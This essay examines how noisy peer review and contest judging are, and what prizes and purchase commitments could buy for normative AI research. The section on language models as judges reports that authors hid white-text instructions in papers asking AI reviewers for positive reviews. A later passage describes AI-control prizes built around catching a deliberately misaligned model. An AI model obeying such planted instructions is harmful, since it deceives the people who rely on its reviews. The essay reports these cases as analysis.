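*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was fairly consistent from one application to the next, but that reviewers differed in how they converted the number of weaknesses they found into a score. One might list three problems and still give an excellent score, while another with the same list might give a mediocre one.

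*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) found that discussion made reviewers agree more within their own panel but not across panels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. A contest panel's unanimous verdict may therefore show only that its members talked to each other. To find out how reliable the verdict is, the funder needs a second panel that never meets the first.

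These results make review look worse than it usually is. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* mentions that the NIH had funded all of these applications, some immediately and others after revision. Reviewers therefore never saw weak applications, and measures of agreement fall when applications are about equally good. Suppose that, across everything the NIH receives, real differences in quality account for a quarter of the variation in individual scores and noise accounts for the rest. If the funded applications have only a quarter of the usual variation in quality, real differences account for just 8% of the variation in their scores, which is about what Carnes and Pier found.

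A much larger study of ordinary applications supports a figure near a quarter. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, with scores from 1 to 7. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves. Depending on the funder, it was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of all the reviewers who scored an application, usually three to five. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

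Hesselberg and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce disagreement between reviewers, and found few. Reviewers the funder had picked for their subject expertise disagreed more than general panel members did, by about 15% of the average disagreement. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Reviewers who did more in-depth assessments disagreed a little less, by about 6%. Stable habits of individual reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so removing a few eccentric reviewers wouldn't help much. The researchers expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to bring modest gains.

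Machine learning has the cleanest experiments, because a large conference has twice had two committees review the same papers. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS sent 166 papers, about a tenth of those submitted, to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who had chaired the conference, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the papers, or 26%. Because both committees rejected most papers, they would have disagreed on only about 35% if they had accepted the same share at random. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected more than half.

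In 2021, when the conference had grown several times larger, the organizers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report disagreement on 23% of the papers. Rerunning the process would have changed about half the list of accepted papers. They also estimate that decisions would be more arbitrary at a more selective conference, which is a concern for a prize with a single winner.

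### Why scores can still predict success

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, found that review scores do predict a grant's results despite this disagreement. They compared the scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants with what the researchers went on to produce, allowing for the applicants' track records. According to the summary in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025), a funded grant with a score one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-up patents.

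Most of the conflict disappears because scores only weakly predict how many citations any one grant will attract. If citations typically vary by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, a 15% drop per standard deviation of score implies a correlation of roughly 0.16. Of two funded grants picked at random, the one with the better score would then attract more citations about 55% of the time. A sample of 130,000 is easily large enough to detect such a weak relationship, but an experiment with 25 applications is too small, and the scores would be little help to a funder choosing between two applications. The NIH scores in Li and Agha's data are also less noisy than one reviewer's opinion, because they are averages over a whole panel.

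*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* also describes a reanalysis of Li and Agha's data in which review scores distinguished the top 2% of grants but barely distinguished among the rest of the top 20%. Within that top fifth, a more productive grant had a better score than a less productive one only about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Funders such as the NIH usually set their cutoff between the best 10% and the best 20%, where the scores are least useful. Even the scores' success at the very top may be partly circular, if well-known scientists get both better scores and more citations because they are well known.

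Reviewers seem able to recognize weak work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund an application 81–82% of the time for the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the time for the top ones. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because two reviewers who both reject nearly everything will agree on most rejections even if their judgements are unrelated. The reviewers' scores were further apart for the poorer applications, but they differed over how bad an application was, which doesn't affect whether it gets funded.

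Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they followed up the 2014 papers. Reviewers' scores correlated with later citations for the rejected papers that eventually appeared elsewhere, but not for the accepted papers. So panels can probably identify the bottom half of applications reliably, and some researchers therefore suggest choosing among the rest by lottery.

### How philosophy fares in front of a panel

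Biomedical reviewers share a rough idea of what a good experiment looks like, but the panels that the sociologist Michèle Lamont studied couldn't assume such agreement. For *How Professors Think* (2009), she interviewed members of panels that awarded fellowships and grants in the humanities and social sciences, and watched some of the panels deliberate. The panels mixed people from several disciplines, as a panel on whom AI should serve probably would.

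Historians mostly agreed on what made good history, and economists on what made good economics, but scholars of English literature disagreed about whether shared standards of quality existed at all. Philosophers tended to think that only other philosophers could judge their work. Panellists from other fields often found philosophy proposals obscure or irrelevant, so a rigorous one could lose to a history proposal that everyone understood.

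To cope, panellists customarily deferred to whoever knew the field and tried to judge each proposal by the standards of its own discipline. These customs keep meetings civil and usually produce a decision. But one philosopher on a panel of seven may effectively decide every philosophy proposal, making the panel's verdict as noisy as a single reviewer's.

Lamont's evidence comes from interviews and observation, so it doesn't include an agreement rate for philosophy. The closest figures cover the humanities as a whole, and they conflict. Hesselberg and colleagues found the most disagreement in the humanities and the least in mathematics and natural science, with a gap of about 13% of the average. But an earlier study they cite, of 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund, found higher reliability in the humanities than in the biosciences. The difference in measures could explain this. Hesselberg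 and colleagues measured how many points apart reviewers were, whereas reliability also rises when the applications differ more from each other. Humanities reviewers could therefore be further apart on a typical proposal and still rank proposals more consistently. The differences between fields are small compared with the noise in all of them.

### Judging proposals and judging finished work

Prizes and retroactive funding seem to have an advantage over grants, because reviewers should find it easier to judge finished work than to guess whether a proposed project will work.

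The agreement rates give little support to the idea that finished work is easier to judge than proposals. If paper scores at NeurIPS followed a bell curve, the disagreement rates imply a correlation between the two committees of about 0.44 in 2014 and 0.56 in 2021. If a committee's decision amounts to averaging three or four independent reviewers, the reliability of one reviewer is between 0.16 and 0.30, almost exactly the range that Hesselberg and colleagues found for grant proposals. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of journal review and found an average of 0.34, only slightly higher. These comparisons mix different fields and pools of work, so they can't rule out an advantage for finished work, but a large one should have shown up.

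Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) offer a closer comparison in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*. They asked researchers in natural language processing to score short written research ideas, then split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked how well the halves agreed on which ideas were among the best and worst. Agreement was 56%, where chance would give 50%. The same calculation gave 66% for papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 72% for papers at ICLR 2024, both machine-learning conferences. Papers may be easier to sort partly because some are plainly bad.

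In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either an expert or a language model. Other experts then reviewed the resulting papers without knowing the source of the ideas. Reviewers had rated the model's ideas as more novel before they were carried out, but afterwards the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on every measure. Reviewers of proposals can apparently overrate ideas that sound good but don't work when tried.

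A moral argument has no experiment that can fail in this way. Judges still learn more from the finished version than from the proposal, because they can look for hidden premises and awkward cases that a two-page summary would leave out. But much of the disagreement about finished papers is over whether a sound result is important, and finishing the work doesn't settle that. I would guess that normative work benefits less than experimental work from being judged after it is finished.

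### Language models as judges

Hiring a dozen experts per entry is expensive. A language model can read every entry for a few dollars, but early tests gave mixed results. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used an automated reviewer built from GPT-4o to predict accept-or-reject decisions for 500 ICLR papers. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment. But when Si, Yang and Hashimoto tried the same kind of reviewer on research ideas, it agreed with the human experts only 43% of the time. Their best model judge, which compared ideas in pairs, agreed with the experts 53% of the time.

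Those models are now more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do. Testing newer models would not fix the other problem, which is that the tests score a model by whether it agrees with human reviewers, who barely agree with each other. A model that judged better than the reviewers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

A funder can also use a model to help human reviewers without letting it decide. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?*, by Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, reports a randomized trial at ICLR 2025 in which a model gave private comments on reviews that were vague or mistaken. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. This may be the more promising use of a model in a normative contest, since it could point out that a judge had misread an argument and still leave the verdict to the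 judge.

Replacing human judges with an AI model would change entrants' incentives. A model with fixed settings can give the same entry the same score every time, which removes one source of noise. But asking it nine times isn't like asking nine people, because all nine answers share the same biases. Entrants can also run the model themselves and rewrite their entries until they score well, or hide instructions to the model in the text. Nikkei Asia reported in July 2025 that researchers at 14 institutions had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, such as a request in white text for a positive review.

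Using a model as the judge creates a further problem when the entries are about what AI systems ought to value. The model's developer has already taken a position on that question, and the model would tend to favour entries close to the values it was trained on. None of these tests had a model judge a philosophical argument, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### From agreement rates to the size of a prize

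These agreement rates can give rough values for p in the judging-noise model, the chance that a judge picks the better of two entries. The conversion needs some assumptions. Quality and errors both follow bell curves. An entry's true quality is the average score it would get from an unlimited number of similar reviewers. The two entries come at random from the same pool, and the difference between high and low effort is about as large as the difference between two such entries. If r is the reliability of the score, then

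p = 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π.

| Who judged what | Reliability | Rough p | Smallest prize, 2 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, proposals that the NIH had funded (Carnes and Pier) | 0.08 | 0.59 | 11c |
| One reviewer, Norwegian proposals (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.18–0.29 | 0.64–0.68 | 5.5c–7c |
| Average of three to five reviewers, Norwegian proposals (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.50–0.65 | 0.75–0.80 | 3.5c–4c |
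| NeurIPS committee, papers, 2014 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 4.5c |
| NeurIPS committee, papers, 2021 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 3.5c–4c |

As before, c is the cost of the extra effort to each entrant. With a small panel at these rates, a prize would be expensive, but not unreasonably so. If high effort means $10,000 of extra work for each of two entrants, a prize of around $40,000 would be enough.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the two entries come at random from the whole pool. A random pair often includes a bad entry, but near the top of a contest the judges are choosing between two good ones. If these differ by half a standard deviation in true quality, one typical reviewer would pick the better one about 58% of the time, and the NeurIPS committees would do so 62–65% of the time. The smallest prize for two entrants then rises to between 6.5c and 12c. For a serious contest with experienced entrants,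 a p of 0.55 to 0.65 seems a better guess than the values in the table.

For normative AI research even that guess may be too generous, because true quality was defined as the average opinion of similar reviewers. In biomedicine that average probably has something to do with which experiments are worth doing. For a question like whose wishes an assistant should follow, it may just reflect which moral views are common among the people the funder invited. Suppose 60% of qualified judges hold one view and 40% hold another, and each votes for the entry that shares their view. A single random judge picks the majority's entry 60% of the time, and a panel of nine picks it 73% of the time. Adding judges therefore only makes the panel better at identifying the more popular view.

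## Prizes and purchase commitments with a fixed target

A fixed target removes most of this judging noise, because a second checker should get the same result as the first. Most of the famous prizes that people cite when proposing one for AI safety had a fixed target.

Disputes still happen when the target is fixed. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for an instrument to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but received part of the money only in 1773, after a bitter argument over the conditions. To judge whether prizes work in general, we need a long series of similar prizes, including forgotten ones, rather than single cases that went well or badly.

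### Ploughs, reapers and medals

The best historical evidence comes from *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), which studied competitions run by the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939. The Society usually announced a year ahead which kinds of farm machinery it would reward at its next annual show, and whether with money or medals. Engineers tested the entries, running reaping machines on working farms at harvest time and using a dynamometer to measure the force needed to pull each plough. The judges could withhold a prize if no entry was good enough. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a machine that would bind sheaves of corn, and a year later they awarded it to an improved model by the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick.

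Brunt and his colleagues collected data on 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards and matched them with British patents. For each type of machinery, they compared years with more or larger prizes to years with fewer or smaller ones. Doubling the prize money for a category raised the number of entrants by about 7%, and each extra medal raised it by about 12%. The number of money prizes seemed to matter much more than their size.

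The effect on invention is less certain. Over the whole century, prizes had no detectable effect on the number of patents. An effect appears only between 1856 and 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle. In those years, a gold medal was associated with 12–16% more patents in its category, while doubling the prize money added less than 1%. Among patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, a sign of their value, the increase with a gold medal was 23%, but this estimate is not statistically significant after controlling for prize money.

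Brunt and colleagues trust the rotation years most because the Society couldn't then direct its prizes to fields that were already advancing fast. That is a good reason, but it doesn't explain why the estimates for the whole century are close to zero, since favoring such fields in other years would have made them too high. Either prizes worked better during the rotation, perhaps because inventors had longer to prepare, or the result is partly luck. Inventors may also have held back finished machines until their category's turn, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were.

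A prize can also just move inventors from one problem to another. The 2011 working paper found no sign that this shift explained the extra patents, but the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), concludes that the shift explains part of the increase.

The finding that medals beat money depends on few cases, since the Society announced only 16 gold medals in the years studied. But it makes sense, because a typical money prize came to about a third of the sale price of a single machine, and in 1848 the manufacturers complained that even winners didn't recover their costs. They entered because farmers bought machines that had won. A medal for the best account of whom an AI system should serve wouldn't attract buyers, but it could still help a philosopher's career, which may be worth more to them than a modest cheque.

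Testing entries properly against a target probably cost the Society far more than the prizes did, even for something as concrete as a plough. It paid out an average of about £150 in prize money per show, in 1871 prices, while its trials cost an estimated £2,000 a year in 1878.

The Royal Society of Arts, another British society, had less success. It at first refused to reward patented inventions, and *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand of its prizes, finds that people with commercially valuable inventions typically patented them and ignored the prizes. The agricultural society avoided this problem by letting inventors win a prize and hold a patent. Prizes for research that nobody would buy don't have to compete with patents, but their funders also can't rely on sales to make up for a small prize.

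### Spaceflight, driverless cars and the Moon

Modern prizes are larger, and their supporters often judge them by how much money they attract. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for a reusable private spacecraft. It drew 26 teams, which together spent more than $100 million, according to Brunt and colleagues. SpaceShipOne won in 2004. Its main backer, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, had put in more than $20 million, so the prize money can't have been his only motive.

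The teams' spending is a cost, so the ratio supporters cite, ten dollars of research for each dollar of prize, doesn't show whether the prize was worthwhile. Suppose the winning flight was worth $60 million to the public. If two teams had spent $20 million each, society would have come out $20 million ahead. If 26 teams spend a total of $100 million to get the same flight, society is $40 million worse off, even though the ratio has risen from 4 to 10. Extra teams do raise the chance that somebody succeeds, and the losers learn things, but the ratio doesn't measure either benefit. It also counts money that the teams would have spent on rockets anyway.

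The Google Lunar XPRIZE shows how misleading the ratio of private spending to prize money paid can be. In 2007 it offered a total of $30 million, most of it for the first private team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back video. The organizers extended the deadline several times, but the contest ended in 2018 without a winner. One team, SpaceIL, reached the Moon in 2019 and crashed. By the time the contest ended, the teams had raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and the funder had paid only a few million in interim awards. By the ratio, this failure did better than the Ansari prize, but the entrants bore nearly all of the loss. Space companies can spread such a loss among investors, but philosophers usually can't.

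The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had more success with a smaller prize. In 2004 it offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a 142-mile desert course. Fifteen vehicles started and none got as far as eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in 2005. This time 195 teams applied, 23 reached the final and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford's was the fastest, at just under seven hours. The teams' total spending is hard to calculate because sponsors lent vehicles and students did much of the work.

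The DARPA contest seems valuable mainly because of the people it brought together. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, and Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon later helped start Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. No one can know how much of this would have happened without the prize. But DARPA could learn from the first race because everyone agreed about the result. When a contest on an open question disappoints, the organizers may be unable to tell whether the problem was the entries, the judges or the question.

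### How the vaccine commitment worked

The best-known advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to it in 2007. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, three economists who had helped to develop or study the idea, describe the scheme in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

The donors first set the conditions a vaccine had to meet to qualify. It had to protect against the strains that cause at least 60% of serious pneumococcal disease in the target region, including three named strains, and pass the usual checks of safety and effectiveness. An independent committee decided which vaccines qualified.

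A company with a qualifying vaccine then signed a ten-year supply agreement. The scheme aimed for 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the $1.5 billion fund depended on how much of that target it promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, could claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

The company collected this money as it sold doses. Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, paid up to $3.50 a dose, with many of those countries contributing. The fund added another $3.50 a dose until the company had used up its $225 million share, which was enough for about 64 million doses. The company had to sell the rest of its promised 300 million doses at no more than $3.50 each, a limit known as the tail price. The donors paid extra at the start to help companies recover the cost of new factories, and in return got a low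 price for years afterwards. Without the cap, a company could have taken the subsidy and then raised its price.

By 2020 three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had been immunized. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives. Some of those children would have been vaccinated without the commitment, so to better estimate its own effect, they compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which reached poor countries at around the same time without such a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the global average nearly five years sooner. Kremer and colleagues accept that this isn't a proper control group, because the two vaccines differ in other ways, such as how much donors and governments cared about each disease.

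Critics dispute how much the donors got for their money. The sociologist Donald Light argued that the companies had already developed their vaccines for rich countries, so the fund rewarded research that was finished or nearly finished. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières complained that the price was too high and that most of the subsidy went to two large companies, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline.

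The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kremer and colleagues describe the vaccine as technologically close when the scheme began, with suitable products already in late trials. The commitment had to secure factories and long contracts. The scheme is decent evidence that a purchase commitment can speed up the supply of a product that nearly exists, but much weaker evidence that one can get people to invent something. Citing it to support a commitment for AI alignment relies on the second claim, which the scheme didn't test.

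Frontier, a group of companies led by the payments firm Stripe, used a similar idea in 2022 when it committed $925 million to buy permanent removal of carbon dioxide by 2030. A tonne of carbon is a convenient unit, but checking that it has been removed can be difficult, for instance when a supplier spreads crushed rock on fields. Frontier also uses expert reviewers to choose its suppliers, so it depends more on judgement than the vaccine scheme did.

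### Puzzles and proofs

In AI, the ARC Prize comes closest to the Society's machinery trials. Its 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. Nobody won the Grand Prize, which required a score of 85% on the organizers' second set of reasoning puzzles. The best entry scored 24%.

The contest also gave prizes for papers, which the organizers judged on their ideas. The awards listed by ARC Prize (2025) add up to $50,000 for the top scores and $87,500 for papers. The best paper, on a tiny model that got about 8% of the puzzles right, won $50,000, twice as much as the best score. The organizers paid more for papers even though they had an unusually good automatic measure, because they wanted new ideas and a score is an imperfect sign of one.

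In 2026, four teams passed the 85% target on puzzles on which every team had fallen short a year earlier. One of them, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries across two puzzle competitions, and that the number of papers rose from 90 to 708. The organizers gave out nearly $1 million. No one won the $700,000 Grand Prize for a newer set of puzzles, in which the system has to work out the rules and the goal of a game for itself.

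The rules had also changed. For the final year of the older puzzles, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* guaranteed $500,000 to the five best entries whether or not anyone reached 85%, with a bonus for passing it. Most of the prize money now depended on rank instead of a fixed score. This may have helped to attract entrants, since they no longer risked competing for a prize that nobody could win, but AI had also improved so much that the effect of the rules is hard to isolate.

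It is also unclear how much of the progress the prize caused. ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) lists a score of 91.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, before the contest closed, and 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. Those companies had their own reasons to build better models. The contest's entrants had to publish their code and work with limited computing power and no internet access. So the prize probably paid for an open version, needing little computing power, of an ability that would have been developed without it. That version still has some value, because the companies had no reason to supply it.

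A benchmark target also needs to specify the test conditions, such as what software the model can use, as well as a percentage. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the newer puzzles with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3% with the organizers' standard software. A contract that promised money for "90% on the benchmark" would have left room for a legal dispute over which score counted.

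Private test questions don't fully prevent training to the test either. When the organizers tested a Gemini model in 2025, its reasoning named the puzzles' correct colours, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned the contest. *ARC Prize 2025* warns that models can become too well adapted to a type of puzzle without having seen the hidden ones. The organizers respond by building new puzzles, which is easier in an annual contest than in a single large prize with a fixed target.

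They have also tried to get competitors to share useful ideas. Halfway through the 2026 contest, ARC Prize (2026) paid $37,500 to the three best entries with published code and encouraged everyone else to copy them. Tufa Labs placed first in that round and still won that part of the contest after publishing its code.

Results are easiest to check in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than any person could read, but it was written in Lean, a formal language for machine-checked proofs, so people had to read only the few lines that state the hypothesis. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, and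 an outside mathematician, Michael Rubinstein, confirmed the result with separate computer checks.

The case also shows that prize money may matter little. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof since 2000, but an AI company can gain far more than that from being first. The target also covers only whether the theorem is true, so a 17-million-line proof meets it even if a human reader can learn almost nothing from it. A 76,000-line version followed five days later, but a prize for a correct proof would have given nobody a reason to write it.

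### Proposals for large AI safety prizes

Several people have proposed much larger prizes for AI safety. *AI safety prizes* (Oscar Delaney, posting as OscarD, 2026) ranks the options by how easily a funder could specify success, and puts hardware for verifying how people use AI chips first. One example is a device that would let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones, which could help countries check that others were keeping to an agreement on training. A funder could offer a prize for a working prototype that met limits on cost and quality, or promise to buy a set number of devices.

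A purchase commitment for a device that restricts data centres would have to work differently from the vaccine fund, which added to a price that Gavi was already willing to pay. Nobody is currently trying to buy a device to restrict their own data centre, so the funder would have to pay the whole price or persuade a government to require the device. A prize for the prototype avoids this problem, but the funder might end up with an excellent prototype that nobody installs.

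The next candidate is AI control, meaning methods for using a powerful model safely even if it is working against its users. A target might require a weak model to catch a stronger, deliberately misaligned one with a minimum success rate and a limited computing budget. This could work much like the ARC Prize. But entrants might learn to catch the kind of misbehaviour the organizers trained into their test model, and real misbehaviour might look different.

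OscarD doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment precisely enough for a technical prize. A funder could instead offer billions of dollars if a varied panel of safety researchers agreed, with high certainty, that someone had solved the problem. OscarD is lukewarm about this, expecting progress to come in many small steps. I think the bigger difficulty is that nobody could plan around such a prize. A team would have to guess whether a future panel would be unanimous on a question that researchers disagree about today, and a cautious panel member could always ask for one more test. OscarD considers AI policy a poor fit for prizes because the quality of a policy project is so subjective, and the same reasoning would exclude most research on values.

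OscarD also gives two reasons to pay later that are unrelated to the target. A donor can invest the money in the meantime, and future AI systems may make judging cheaper. Both would apply to normative research, but the second is weaker there because an AI judge's decisions would reflect its developer's views on the question.

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, had reached a similar conclusion in autumn 2022, after spending about 16 hours looking into an alignment prize of up to $1 billion. It found that the main obstacle was the lack of a question that was worth that much and whose solution people could recognize. It suggested waiting for a question that nearly all alignment researchers accepted and that a strong sceptic had tried to find flaws in.

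The study also tried to estimate the hourly price of the research such a prize would attract. It guessed that people had spent seven million hours on the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, which include the Riemann hypothesis, and that an alignment prize might attract a fortieth as much work. At $1 billion, that comes to about $5,700 an hour. The guesses are very rough, and the calculation assumes the whole prize is paid, even though an absolute prize costs almost nothing if nobody wins. More usefully, the study notes that a $100 million prize might attract nearly as many people, at about a tenth of the price per hour.

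This fits the evidence on medals. In a comment on OscarD's post, Austin argued that fans of prizes overrate large sums of money and underrate the work of finding entrants and giving them quick feedback. He gave the example of a book-review contest that found good writers with much less money than some essay prizes had. Another commenter, Chris Leong, replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige. Both may be right if a funder needs enough money to be taken seriously but gains little from adding more.

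### What a commitment for the normative question would buy

An advance market commitment pays by the unit, and it isn't obvious what would count as a unit of research on whose wishes an AI assistant should follow when its user's instructions harm outsiders.

The closest copy of the vaccine scheme would subsidize the assistant itself. Donors might add $2 a month for every subscriber to an assistant that follows an approved rule about harm to outsiders. Subscribers are easy to count, but someone has to approve the rule before the commitment can start, and the donors wanted to fund the research needed to choose that rule.

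The subsidy would also lack one of the vaccine scheme's safeguards. Companies were paid only if countries asked for the vaccine, so a vaccine that passed the formal tests but was useless in practice would have earned little. Under the subsidy, the buyer is the user who complains rather than the neighbour who needs protection, so companies would look for the approved rule that users noticed least.

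A funder could instead pay researchers each time an AI company adopts a rule they wrote. The funder wouldn't have to choose a rule in advance, and it could check a company's published policies to see whether the company had adopted one. But the companies would then decide what counts as a good answer. If one rule would cost a company $3 million a year in lost business and another $100,000, the second will spread faster, and researchers who want to be paid will write rules like it. The funder could require a minimum level of protection for outsiders, but to set that level it would have to answer much of the question itself. There are also only a few leading AI companies, so a dozen people might make all the adoption decisions, and researchers could simply lobby them.

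Audits look more promising because they are a service with a price. An auditor could give a model a thousand requests that affect outsiders and report how often the model follows its developer's stated rule. Donors could top up the fee for each audit. Paying by the audit would encourage quick, shallow ones, and companies that chose their own auditors would prefer lenient ones. A funder could probably control both problems by assigning auditors at random and sometimes testing them with a model that has known faults.

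Such a commitment might be worth having, but it would pay only for enforcing rules, so a model that faithfully follows an unfair rule would pass. If companies could choose which rule the auditor tested, those with vague or undemanding rules would pass most easily, which would give every company a reason to ask less of its models.

The funder could also buy test cases, for example by paying $500 for every new one in which at least nine out of ten independent judges agreed about what the assistant should do. These would have some moral content, and developers could use them to train and test their models. But writers would earn the most by submitting easy cases. The funder would soon own thousands of examples in which an assistant should refuse to help someone poison a neighbour, and very few about whether it should help with an unfair but legal complaint to the landlord.

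To get harder cases, the funder could pay only when judges disagreed at first and then agreed after reading the author's argument. Of these units, this one comes closest to moral reasoning. But the funder would still pay as much for a persuasive bad argument as for a good one, and payment would depend on which ten judges it had hired.

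## Essay and proposal contests on open questions

A funder that can't specify a target can still announce a question, collect answers and pay for the ones its judges like best. European academies did this for moral philosophy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and AI safety funders have done it since 2017. The academies' records show whether their judges' choices held up over time. The AI contests are too recent to assess that way, but some of their judges published much more about their reasons.

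### Academies that set moral questions

For *The Enlightenment in Practice* (2012), the historian Jeremy Caradonna counted more than 2,000 academic prize contests in France between 1670 and 1794. They probably drew well over 10,000 entries. Entrants usually put a motto on the essay and their name in a sealed envelope, so that the judges wouldn't know who wrote it. Many contests called for poems, speeches or practical advice, but some posed moral questions with no agreed answer.

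In 1749 the Academy of Dijon asked whether the revival of the sciences and arts had helped to purify morals. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a little-known writer and musician in his late thirties, argued that the revival had corrupted them. The academy promoted the sciences and arts, but its judges gave his essay their medal in 1750. The essay started a long public quarrel and made Rousseau famous.

The contest almost certainly caused the essay, since Rousseau said that reading the question turned him into another man. It may also have shaped his argument. According to the writer Jean-François Marmontel, Rousseau meant to defend the arts until Denis Diderot pointed out that everyone else would do that, though Rousseau told the story differently. If Marmontel was right, a contest can push entrants towards a view that stands out, as well as towards one that pleases the judges.

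Rousseau entered again, and lost, when the same academy asked about the origin of inequality and whether natural law authorizes it. According to the academy's records, the judges didn't finish his entry because it was too long. In 1754 they gave the prize to an abbé named Talbert, whom hardly anyone reads now. Rousseau's entry, the second *Discourse*, became one of the most influential works of political philosophy of its century. He later wrote that he had never expected it to win, because academies don't set up prizes for work of that kind.

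For its 1763 essay prize, the Berlin academy asked whether the first principles of theology and morality can be proved in the same way as the truths of geometry. Moses Mendelssohn won. Immanuel Kant, then an unsalaried lecturer, came second with an essay that left open whether reason or feeling supplies the first principles of morality. The academy called his essay nearly as good as Mendelssohn's.

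The Royal Danish Society held an essay contest on the foundation of morality. Arthur Schopenhauer sent the only entry, but in 1840 the Society refused to give him the prize. It said that he had misread the question, failed to prove his case, and insulted recent philosophers, chiefly Hegel and Fichte. A Norwegian society had given him a medal for an essay on free will the year before. The Danish contest is an example of the hold-up problem, because the funder kept its money and the entrant had no way to show that his essay deserved it.

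Later readers rank Rousseau above Talbert and Kant above Mendelssohn, and they still read Schopenhauer's essay. Judged by fame, which is a poor test, the judges got one verdict out of four right. Kant's essay is famous largely because of the books he wrote much later, which the judges couldn't have foreseen. People remember these four contests because somebody famous entered. The forgotten ones may include many sensible verdicts and many dull essays.

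Rousseau wrote his second *Discourse* and Schopenhauer wrote his essay because an academy had posed a question, though neither won the prize. Choosing a good question may matter more than judging the entries well, at least when the question reaches someone with something to say.

### A prize that ran short of entrants

The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded it and at first ran it with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev. They asked for technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about AI alignment and set no formal criteria for judging them. The first round went so well that they raised the prize money from the planned $5,000 to $15,000 (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement*).

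| Round | Entries | Awards | Prize money | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | about $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | about $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | about $835 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The wiki entry *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000. Those figures match the organizers' announcements, so $60,000 is almost certainly right.

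The last column of the table is puzzling because the average entry earned more than five times as much in the fourth round as in the first, yet only a quarter as many people entered. If people mainly cared about their expected winnings, entries should have recovered once the field thinned out. The wiki entry lists two problems raised when the prize closed: it had too little prestige, and it took too much of the organizers' time. One organizer also thought that the novelty had worn off, that nobody does good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that offering ten times as much would mostly have attracted bad entries.

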